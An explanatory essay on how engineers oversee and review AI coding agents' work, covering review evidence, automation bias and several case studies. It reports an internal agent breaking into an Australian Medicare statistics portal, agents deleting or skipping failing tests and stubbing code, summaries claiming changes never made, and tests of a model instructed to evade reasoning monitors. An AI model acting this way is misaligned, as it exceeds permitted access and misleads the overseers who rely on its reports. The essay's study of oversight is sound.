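In the United States, a licensed professional engineer may seal a design only if she was in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) takes this to mean active involvement from conception to completion, and says that reviewing documents after others have prepared them is not enough. Its ethics board applied the idea to AI in Case 24-02, about an environmental engineer who used one AI tool to draft a report and another to produce design documents. He checked the report thoroughly but gave the design only a high-level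 review, and his client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board did not consider using an AI design tool unethical in itself, but it found that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the design.

This standard is much stricter than most code review. An engineer who first sees a change when it arrives for approval would not meet it, however carefully she read the diff. She would need to have taken part earlier, for example by setting the task, choosing the approach and deciding how to test the result. Few people could do that for forty unrelated changes a day. The standard also gives the engineer some protection. If she was not in responsible charge, she has a professional duty to refuse to sign, and she can cite that duty to her manager. Most software engineers have no licence or seal, so they have no such rule to cite.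 The board's opinions are advisory, and state licensing authorities, not the board, can discipline an engineer.

The EDPS paper concentrates on the workplace. It is not binding and does not interpret the law, but it covers several things that the AI Act leaves out. EDPS asks organisations to give overseers enough time, let them override a system without fearing for their position, and include real examples of the system's failures in their training. Overseers should also have expertise in the relevant field when they could not judge a decision without it. EDPS insists that organisations should not use the overseer as a scapegoat. If a controller misses a critical alert, it wants investigators to ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. The equivalent question for an engineer is why the team sent forty changes a day to one person.

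The EDPS was writing about automated decisions that affect people's lives, such as decisions about benefits, loans and medical diagnoses, so applying its advice to code is an extrapolation. Its points about time and authority carry over easily, as does its warning that human oversight cannot make up for a defective system. If a team's agents produce so many faults that only a superb reviewer could catch them, the team should fix the agents or use them less.

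### What builders and deployers owe the reviewer

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, gives the fullest account of these duties for AI agents. Passi also worked on the interviews with 17 developers about their oversight habits, so the two studies are not entirely independent. The fallacy is the belief that putting a person in the loop is enough to make an agent safe. When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission before important actions and users could interrupt it. Passi and Singh quote this claim and reply that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot follow the agent's work well enough to know when to press it.

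Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Intervention depends on the other three, but in the systems they studied, builders had put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control. They think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. As a result, the person overseeing the agent can intervene but has little basis for deciding whether she should, which Sterz would describe as causal power without epistemic access.

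Their main evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing coding agents on ordinary scientific tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result. Anyone who approved the output based only on the number would have been right by luck.

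Full records do not solve the problem either, because they can take too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it would take about half an hour at a normal speed, though a person could answer the question with a list of birthplaces and a map. The engineer with twelve minutes per change would not have time to read one such log, let alone forty.

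Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of an output and see the steps that produced it. Builders should also explain what each setting does, and choose what to show according to the task and the user's expertise. An expert doing high-stakes work may need to see the steps in detail, while a novice may be better off with alerts and a summary.

Passi and Singh say that an organisation deploying an agent should specify, before anyone relies on it, who can halt it, revoke its access, demand another run or contest a result. The organisation should give those people time, training and authority, and count oversight as part of their job instead of adding it to a full workload. Before adopting an agent, it should also secure the right to see the relevant logs and commission an independent review after an incident, so that it does not depend on the vendor's goodwill. Otherwise, Passi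 and Singh warn, users become moral crumple zones, taking the blame for decisions that builders and managers made earlier.

A small laboratory testing agents under controlled conditions differs from a software company with customers waiting, and Passi and Singh did not test whether their recommendations reduce failures. Some of the recommendations would also slow the work down. Passi and Singh accept this and argue that organisations need the friction of documentation, approvals and reviews. A company that adopted agents for speed may disagree, but it should then be prepared to answer for the failures itself.

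### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

In October 2026 OpenAI had to answer for an agent whose actions no reviewer had approved. The agent was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, and used this to read internal files and create a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

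OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, about four weeks later and 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address for security tips from the public, and agency staff found the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent, so the government was responsible for part of the delay.

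Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in public before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the head of the company, had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon apologised for the breach and OpenAI's handling of it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he attributed the delay to staff treating the breach as a technical matter and wanting to contact their technical counterparts. He agreed that they should have gone straight to ministers.

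Kwon also said that OpenAI would now notify those affected by an incident even before it fully understood what had happened. He said the company now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorized internet use. According to Kwon, these changes had allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, though the 48-hour figure is OpenAI's own.

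Kwon answered because of the post he held, regardless of who had set the agent's task. This allows an organisation to be accountable without finding a culprit among its staff, and it kept the nearest engineer from becoming the crumple zone. OpenAI explained itself and answered questions, but it bore few consequences beyond embarrassment. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face penalties. The legal point is less settled than it sounds, because the same report says the federal police had opened no investigation, since nobody had formally reported a crime, and not that they had found the agent's conduct lawful.

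The case also supports Passi and Singh's warning about relying on a vendor's goodwill. AI companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes. In November the Australian government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and said it would make companies report immediately when a model acts out of control, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that can test models independently and impose penalties. Officials are considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing serious wrong, which could make a company answer for its precautions without proof that a particular employee was at fault. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. Without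 that protection, they would have less reason to search billions of old runs, which is how this breach was discovered.

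## Interpreting the evidence an agent hands over

Suppose an online shop is losing orders because some card payments fail. An engineer asks an agent to fix this, and the agent changes the checkout code so that it retries a failed payment up to three times. Every test passes. A week after the release, a customer complains that the shop has charged her twice for one pair of shoes.

To charge a card, the shop's server sends a request to a payment company, which takes the money and sends back a confirmation. This time the payment company took the money, but the confirmation never arrived, so the server timed out and treated the payment as failed. The old code would have stopped there, leaving a paid order marked as unpaid. The agent's code sent the request again, and the payment company took the money a second time.

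The reviewer who approved the change could have checked the diff, the test results, the agent's plan, summary and trace, and the program's behaviour in a trial run, found nothing false in any of them, and still missed the fault. To find it, she had to ask how the code determines that the first payment failed.

### The diff

A program produces the diff by comparing two versions of the files, so the diff does not depend on the agent's account of its work. It shows which lines changed, but not what those lines do when they run or how they affect code elsewhere.

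In the shop's case, the diff shows a short loop that tries to charge the card up to three times. No line in it looks wrong, but the agent left out a unique reference for each purchase. Sending the same reference with every attempt would let the payment company recognise a repeat and decline to charge again. A reviewer who has dealt with lost confirmations will look for that reference, but nothing in the diff shows other reviewers that it is missing.

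The code-hosting company GitHub warns reviewers about code that "compiles, passes every test, and is wrong". Its *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* advises them to pick the most critical path in the diff and follow it from input to output. In the shop's code, the reviewer would follow the request out to the payment company and the reply back, asking what happens if either goes missing. She would find the double charge fairly quickly this way, but she would have to think about the payment company's side, which the diff does not include.

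GitHub also tells reviewers to look at changes to the tests and automated checks before reading the rest of the code. Some agents delete a failing test or mark it to be skipped. The remaining tests then all pass, so the reviewer has to find the change in the diff.

### Test results

A passing test shows that the program produced the expected result on the test's inputs, so its value depends on who chose those inputs and the expected result. The agent that wrote the shop's retry loop also wrote its test. The test replaces the payment company with a mock, which is code that imitates it. The mock refuses the first request and accepts the second, and the test confirms that the shop marks the order as paid. The agent assumed that a payment without a confirmation had failed, so it never wrote a mock that takes the money and then loses the confirmation.

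When an agent writes both the code and its test, the test is not independent evidence, because one mistaken assumption can shape both. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes this point and adds that a test is no longer an unseen check once the agent has used its result to revise the code. In an experiment it describes, an AI tool generated tests for fixes written by older models. Of the fixes that passed, 50 of the 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of the 176 by GPT-4o failed an evaluation that the researchers had held back.

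Seeing the code first seems to make an agent's tests worse. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites research by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis in which tests generated after seeing faulty code caught fewer faults than tests generated independently. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of the test code in 33,596 pull requests by agents, cites experiments in which generated tests often recorded what a program did instead of what it should do. An agent that read the retry loop could likewise have written a test that required the loop's fault, a second charge after a lost confirmation.

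By the usual measures, agents write good tests. One measure is the mutation score, the share of small, deliberately planted faults that the tests catch. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), three agents averaged about 0.65 and people 0.57, although one of the agents scored slightly below the people. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) tested the expectation that agents' checks would be clearly weaker than human ones and found no large gap. But according to *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), mutation scores are informative mainly when the existing code is correct, and are less reliable for judging whether tests will find bugs already in it. The shop's test could score well because it would catch a planted fault that stopped the loop after one attempt. The main objection to an agent's tests is therefore their lack of independence, which remains even if the tests are better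 written.

Even a test that recreated the lost confirmation might miss the fault. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) distinguishes triggering a fault, which means making the program misbehave, from detecting it, which also requires a correct expectation that the program fails to meet. If the mock took the money and dropped the confirmation, the test would trigger the double charge. But it would still pass if it checked only that the shop had marked the order as paid, so it would have to count the charges to detect the fault.

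Xu and Wu tested whether an agent's passing checks show that it has fixed a bug. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, 110 repair tasks from open-source projects, then reran its checks on the original faulty code, the agent's version and the developers' own fix. A check that also passes on the faulty code cannot show that the bug is gone. Of the passing checks that Xu and Wu could compare in this way, 46% also passed on the faulty code. Without added reminders, 24% of the agent's runs ended with a submitted fix supported only by such checks.

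The researchers also tried telling the agent, after each passing check, whether the check passed on the old code too. The share of runs that relied entirely on uninformative checks fell to 14%, compared with 21% when the agent got only a general reminder to think about its evidence. This feedback gave a reviewer better grounds for judging the fixes, but the share of successful repairs showed no detectable improvement, staying at about two-thirds.

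A reviewer can apply the same idea by asking for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, as GitHub recommends. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports that engineers who reviewed AI-written bug fixes strongly preferred fixes that came with such a test. This is a good rule, but the shop's test satisfies it and still misses the double charge. The test fails on the old code, which gave up after a refused payment, and passes on the new code, which tries again. That establishes that the agent fixed the reported problem, but not whether it created another. To catch the double charge, the reviewer needs a test of something that used to work. If she deliberately drops the confirmation and counts the charges, she will find one with the old code and two with the new.

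A failing test doesn't prove that the code is wrong either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, and that these tests can be too strict for other valid solutions. Suppose the shop had a test that required a second request after every missing confirmation. A better fix that first checked with the payment company whether it had already taken the money would fail that test.

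### Maintainers' judgements of code that had passed

Tests written by people are incomplete evidence too. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared test results with human judgement in two studies. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, the agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR's researchers then examined 15 of the agent's changes and found none that the projects could merge as it stood.

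Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not implement its core functionality correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four ready to merge. The sample was very small, and METR's researchers, rather than the projects' maintainers, judged the code.

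The second study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was larger, and its reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 agent changes, 265 of which had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change.

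The maintainers would have merged roughly a third to a half of the agent changes that passed. They would have merged only 68% of the human changes, all of which the projects had accepted, so some of the rejections reflect differences of opinion. METR adjusted for this by counting a 68% merge rate as 100%. After this adjustment, the maintainers still rejected about half of the agent changes that had passed.

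They gave three main reasons. Some changes did not solve the problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two matter most here because many people expect tests to rule them out. These tests missed such problems even though the agents had not written them.

The models in the second study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current agents may do considerably better. Each agent also had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems. But METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The exact share is therefore a poor guide to how much a reviewer would reject today. The study is better evidence that automated pass rates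 and maintainers' approval rates can differ widely.

### The plan and the summary

An agent's plan shows what it proposed to do. The shop's plan might be for the server to wait two seconds after a failed payment and try again, up to three times. It is easiest to ask how the server will know that a payment has failed at this stage, before anyone has written any code.

The plan does not show whether the agent followed it. On the blog Tech Trenches, a developer describes having two agents criticise the plan for a redesigned chat feature. They found 12 problems before coding began, but the developer still counted 32 corrections across 17 pull requests after implementation. In one case, the agent had used a stock icon where the design specified a custom one. A reviewer who read only the design would have believed the custom icon was there.

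An agent's summary of its finished work can describe work it never did. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five agents with the code. They classed 1.7% of the descriptions as seriously inconsistent with it, and the rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45% of these, the description claimed changes the agent had not made, and in another 22% it left out significant changes.

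The figure of 1.7% is rough. Gong and colleagues used a score that compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed, and checks whether the files and the type of task match. When they tested the score against descriptions they had labelled by hand, it missed almost half of the mismatches. It also can't check whether a claim about the code's behaviour is true. The shop's summary might read, "Failed payments are now retried up to three times. All tests pass." The score probably wouldn't flag that, and most readers wouldn't notice a problem either. The only error is the word "failed", since some of those payments have gone through.

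A summary still helps the reviewer decide where to look. It also lists claims to check against the diff, starting with whether the agent made the changes at all.

### The agent trace

The actions in a trace are better evidence than the stated reasoning. The software that runs the agent can log which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and what they returned. That log is good evidence of what the agent did, provided the agent can't alter it. The model writes the stated reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its result.

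In the shop's case, the agent's actions could show that it never opened the payment company's documentation. Their order also matters, because a test that passed before the agent's last edit does not show that the final version works. A record of the work can also reveal a bad method behind an acceptable answer, as in Passi and Singh's fruit-fly case.

An agent's stated reasoning might contain a mistake in plain words, such as "The request timed out, so the payment failed." A reviewer who read that sentence would know to ask whether the payment went through despite the timeout. But she can't conclude much if the sentence is missing, because the agent may have relied on the same assumption without writing it down.

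Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest model at the time, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI judged Astra better behaved overall. These results don't show that the agent in the shop would hide anything during an ordinary coding task, but a reviewer still shouldn't treat reasoning with no visible problems as proof that the work is sound. She can use the reasoning to find questions, then look for the answers in the agent's actions and code.

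### A trial run

A trial run shows how the assembled program behaves under the conditions tested. It can reveal faults that are hard to see in a diff. The developer at Tech Trenches has an agent operate the finished application in a browser. The agent checks the layout on a phone-sized screen, sends messages and confirms that they reach the database. It saves a screenshot of each check, so the developer can compare it with the design.

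The trial doesn't show what happens under conditions that nobody tried. At the shop, the reviewer might place an order with a test card that the payment company refuses, then see the retry succeed with a working card. She would see one order and one charge. The fault occurs when a confirmation gets lost, which is rare, so she could repeat this test all afternoon without triggering it.

Once she has thought of the question, however, she can answer it better with a trial run than with any of the other evidence. She can cut the connection after the payment company takes the money but before its confirmation arrives. She then has to check the payment company's list of charges, because the shop received confirmation of only one charge and its own database will show one paid order. If the agent chooses the conditions and the records to inspect, the trial has the same weakness as the agent's tests.

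### Four shortcuts in review

Few developers can review all this evidence for every change. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts among the developers they interviewed, which the researchers regard as necessary adaptations to the amount of material. Most tasks in the study were small, which made the shortcuts safer than they would be after a long agent run.

Whether a shortcut is reasonable depends largely on what the code is for. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) suggests considering what happens when the code breaks, how long people will keep it, and how many people need to understand it. A developer working alone on a program with no users can reasonably rely on tests and automation. The shop has much less room for shortcuts because it handles customers' money.

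Some developers treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. One looked only at the plan and the result and did not care what happened in between. This is reasonable when the task is small enough that a glance at the diff would reveal any departure from the plan, or when the code is a throwaway prototype. This approach wouldn't have helped at the shop, where the agent did exactly what the plan said and the reviewer needed to question the plan itself.

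Developers also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One participant said that, with good enough tests, "we can treat the source folder as a complete black box". He said this would work only if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them, and if the specification captured everything the product's designers wanted. The shortcut is reasonable when those conditions roughly hold and a missed fault would be easy to fix. For the shop's payments, somebody would have had to anticipate the lost confirmation, which is most of the work the shortcut is meant to save.

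The third shortcut was to skim the agent's output, reasons and summaries for signs of trouble. One developer checked that the agent had not overlooked important files. Another read the name of each new function and asked the agent whether the function was needed. Skimming works for faults that stand out, such as an unexpected file or a deleted test, and is a sensible way to choose which parts to read closely, but it rarely reveals what the agent left out. One participant had the agent draw a diagram of the data flow in a large change. At the shop, such a diagram would probably show an arrow from "payment failed" to "try again", which looks sensible.

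Finally, developers trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought they "looked legit", though he admitted he was no judge of Go. Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias here, because developers relied on the agent most where they were least able to check it. Trusting the agent this way is reasonable for a prototype, or when a colleague who knows the subject will also review the work.

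One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the answers are right if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but two agents can easily share an assumption, especially one in the prompt. If an engineer asks both to "retry failed payments", both may assume that the payments really did fail. An engineer who has never worked on payments should show the change to someone who has.

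## Challenging an agent's work under time pressure

Suppose the reviewer at the online shop has worked on payments for years and knows that confirmations sometimes get lost. She has nine other changes to review before lunch, the tests have passed, and the agent's last thirty changes were fine. She reads the retry loop, sees nothing odd and approves it. She would have spotted the double charge within a minute if a colleague had asked her what happens when a confirmation goes missing, but nobody asked and the question didn't occur to her.

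### Automation bias

Psychologists have studied lapses like this for decades, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished complacency, in which people monitor a machine too little because they expect it to work, from automation bias, in which they accept its advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their explanation that both are problems of attention. When several tasks compete for people's limited attention, they tend to withdraw it from the one a machine seems to be handling well. On this account, the shop's reviewer lapses because she focuses on where she expects trouble and is wrong about where it is, not because she is lazy.

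Automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem that the machine did not flag, or to act on wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks. A code reviewer might overlook a problem by approving a retry loop because no test failed. She might also act on wrong advice if she asks the agent whether a retry could charge a customer twice and believes it when it wrongly says no.

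Experience helps reviewers resist an AI's wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a product that was wrong so often would probably lose its users' trust. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers knew how to rate these images, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

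Experiments with language models show a more mixed pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first on their own. They then saw the answer of a language model that searches and cites medical literature, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

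In 48 of the decisions, however, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported the model. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomize whether the citations seemed supportive, so harder questions may have produced both the misleading citations and the changes of mind. But the physicians clearly considered the citations rather than deferring to the model blindly, and they often misjudged them. An agent's passing tests and tidy summary could mislead a code reviewer in the same way.

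Explanations are not a reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Training in the use of AI is not enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with such training could consult a language model or ignore it. The model's advice contained errors for only one of the two groups. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. Both groups had AI, so the gap compares bad advice with good advice, although the newsletter treats it as the effect of using AI at all. Some of the gap would appear even among sensibly cautious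 physicians, because good advice helps.

Time pressure may not make people accept wrong advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 67 of 560 assessments made with AI support, they changed their answer to match the AI's, and 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 were about 7% of all the assessments, and the rate was the same with and without time pressure. The experts' estimates seemed to be further off when they were short of time, but there were too few cases for a statistical test. A code reviewer in a hurry also may not open every file, a problem this experiment could not show because the experts looked at every sample.

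Holding people accountable seems to reduce automation bias somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of the bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. In a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found less of it among people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Requiring a named sign-off could therefore make a reviewer more careful, as long as her employer judges her on the errors she misses and not on how fast she works.

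Some teams give the reviewer a second AI tool that comments on the code before she reads it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received such comments. The comments redirected their attention, and they found more minor issues but no additional serious ones. They also saved no time. At the shop, a comment about a variable name in the retry loop would give the reviewer something to fix and make her feel she had reviewed the change.

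### When faults become rare

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many images without a target, people give up sooner, and later experiments suggest that they also become less willing to call a doubtful object a target.

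Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) objected that many of these misses were hasty key presses, which largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that with harder images, the effect persisted even when volunteers could make such corrections. The effect also appears among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) slipped known cases into radiologists' routine breast cancer screening, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a test where half the patients had cancer.

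This suggests that code reviewers may miss a larger share of the faults when an agent is more reliable. If one change in ten has a serious fault, a reviewer finds faults often enough to keep looking, but if only one in two hundred does, she may go for weeks without finding any and will probably start to read faster. Automation bias would have the same effect, because each good change gives her another reason to trust the agent.

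The hypothesis could be wrong, because a reviewer has to reason about code as well as look at it, can take several minutes over one change, and can run a program whose result doesn't depend on her alertness. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) also provides some contrary evidence from medicine. When the model's developers tested it with pathologists, its prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the wrong prediction in only 12. There would probably be more such cases if rare errors had made the pathologists careless. But they knew they were in a trial, which may have kept them more alert than a reviewer doing routine work.

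### Counting escaped defects

An escaped defect is a fault that passes review and reaches use. A simple formula shows how the volume of work, the quality of the agent and the sharpness of the reviewer combine:

escaped defects = changes × share defective × (1 − share of defects caught)

In this example, whose numbers are invented, a team makes 10 changes a week, 10% of them are defective, and reviewers catch 70% of the defects. On average, 0.3 defects escape each week, or about one every three weeks. The team then adopts agents and makes 20 changes a week.

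| Situation | Changes | Share defective | Share caught | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | 10% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Twice the changes, same quality of review | 20 | 10% | 70% | 0.6 |
| Twice the changes, weaker review | 20 | 10% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Weaker review, better agent | 20 | 3% | 50% | 0.3 |

Doubling the number of changes doubles the number of escaped defects even if reviewers still catch the same share. If the extra load also means that they catch only half the defects, one escapes every week. To get back to 0.3 a week, the share of defective changes would have to fall from 10% to 3%. So even if an agent made no more mistakes per change than people do, more than three times as many defects would reach this team's customers.

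By the same formula, at the miss rates that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured, people looking through 1,000 images would miss about 35 tools if half the images contained one, 16 if a tenth did, and 3 if one in a hundred did. As tools become rarer, people miss a larger share of them but far fewer in total. If code review works similarly, a more reliable agent is still well worth having. Reducing the share of defective changes from 10% to 1% would mean fewer defects escaped review, unless the team also made more than five times as many changes.

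The greater risk is that a team keeps relying on a catch rate it measured when faults were common. If its reviewers missed 16% of the defects then, it would expect 1.6 defects to get past review in every 1,000 changes from the better agent, when the true figure would be 3. That difference may not matter for a button label, but for payments it might affect whether the team builds another safeguard.

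The formula treats all defects alike, although a double charge is worse than a misspelt label. It also ignores changes with several defects. The share of defects that reviewers catch is hard to measure, because a team knows which defects its reviewers found and which ones customers complained about, but not how many are still in the code.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Agents can produce more code than anyone could read, however sharp the reviewer is. This happened in May 2026 with Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's model Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising them, and the work took 11 days from start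 to merge. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used one of its models before its release.

The old Zig code came to 535,496 lines, excluding comments. At an assumed rate of 400 lines an hour, reading it would take about 1,339 hours, but 11 days contain only 264. Sumner would have had to read about five times as fast, without sleeping. The assumed rate is in line with the advice of SmartBear, a company that sells review software, which studied code reviews at Cisco in 2006 and recommended staying below about 500 lines an hour. The pull request added more than a million lines, which would take at least 2,500 hours to read at the same rate.

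Sumner read "a lot of the code", comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but he relied mainly on other evidence, most importantly Bun's existing test suite. The suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions, and it makes over a million individual checks. Unlike tests that agents write for their own code, these were independent of the agents' work because they existed before the agents wrote any Rust. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were actually running.

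He also had two copies of Claude review each piece of code that another copy had written. The reviewers saw only the diff, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same piece of memory twice. Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. When a fault kept coming back, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with stubs and justified these workarounds in long comments, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

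According to Bun, the port introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that worked before, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked a condition and also added a file to a list. Zig always ran the line, but Rust dropped it from the version that users receive, so the file was never added. The line looks nearly identical in both languages, so a reviewer could miss the fault, just as the reviewer at sketch.dev missed a changed word. More time would not have revealed it to someone who didn't know how Rust treats such a line.

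So nobody could have read every line, and doing so would not have helped much with these faults. But a port is an unusually favourable case, because the old program defined what the new one should do and a very large test suite already existed. An agent that builds a new feature usually has neither. The count of 19 also covers only the regressions that somebody has noticed. Sumner can explain why he thought the method was good enough, which is a real form of accountability but a different one from knowing the code.

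### A company that doubled its pull requests

Most teams come under the same pressure more gradually. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI. In their main estimate, using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, though this is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it.

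The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

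Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read the code and had nothing to add. But the typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Some of the additional changes probably needed comments they didn't get.

Despite this, the usual signs of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly. One interpretation is that the lost human review had never been very useful.

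The flat revert rate is evidence against a collapse. If thinner review had let through many plainly broken changes, developers would have had to undo many of them, and the revert rate would have risen. He and colleagues draw no further conclusion from it.

Even at a steady failure rate, more changes mean more failures, and customers are affected by the number of failures rather than the rate. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. A count of reverts also leaves out faults that developers repair with a new change, faults that nobody has noticed yet, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. At the online shop, the engineers would probably add the missing reference to the retry loop and keep the rest, so the records would show no revert.

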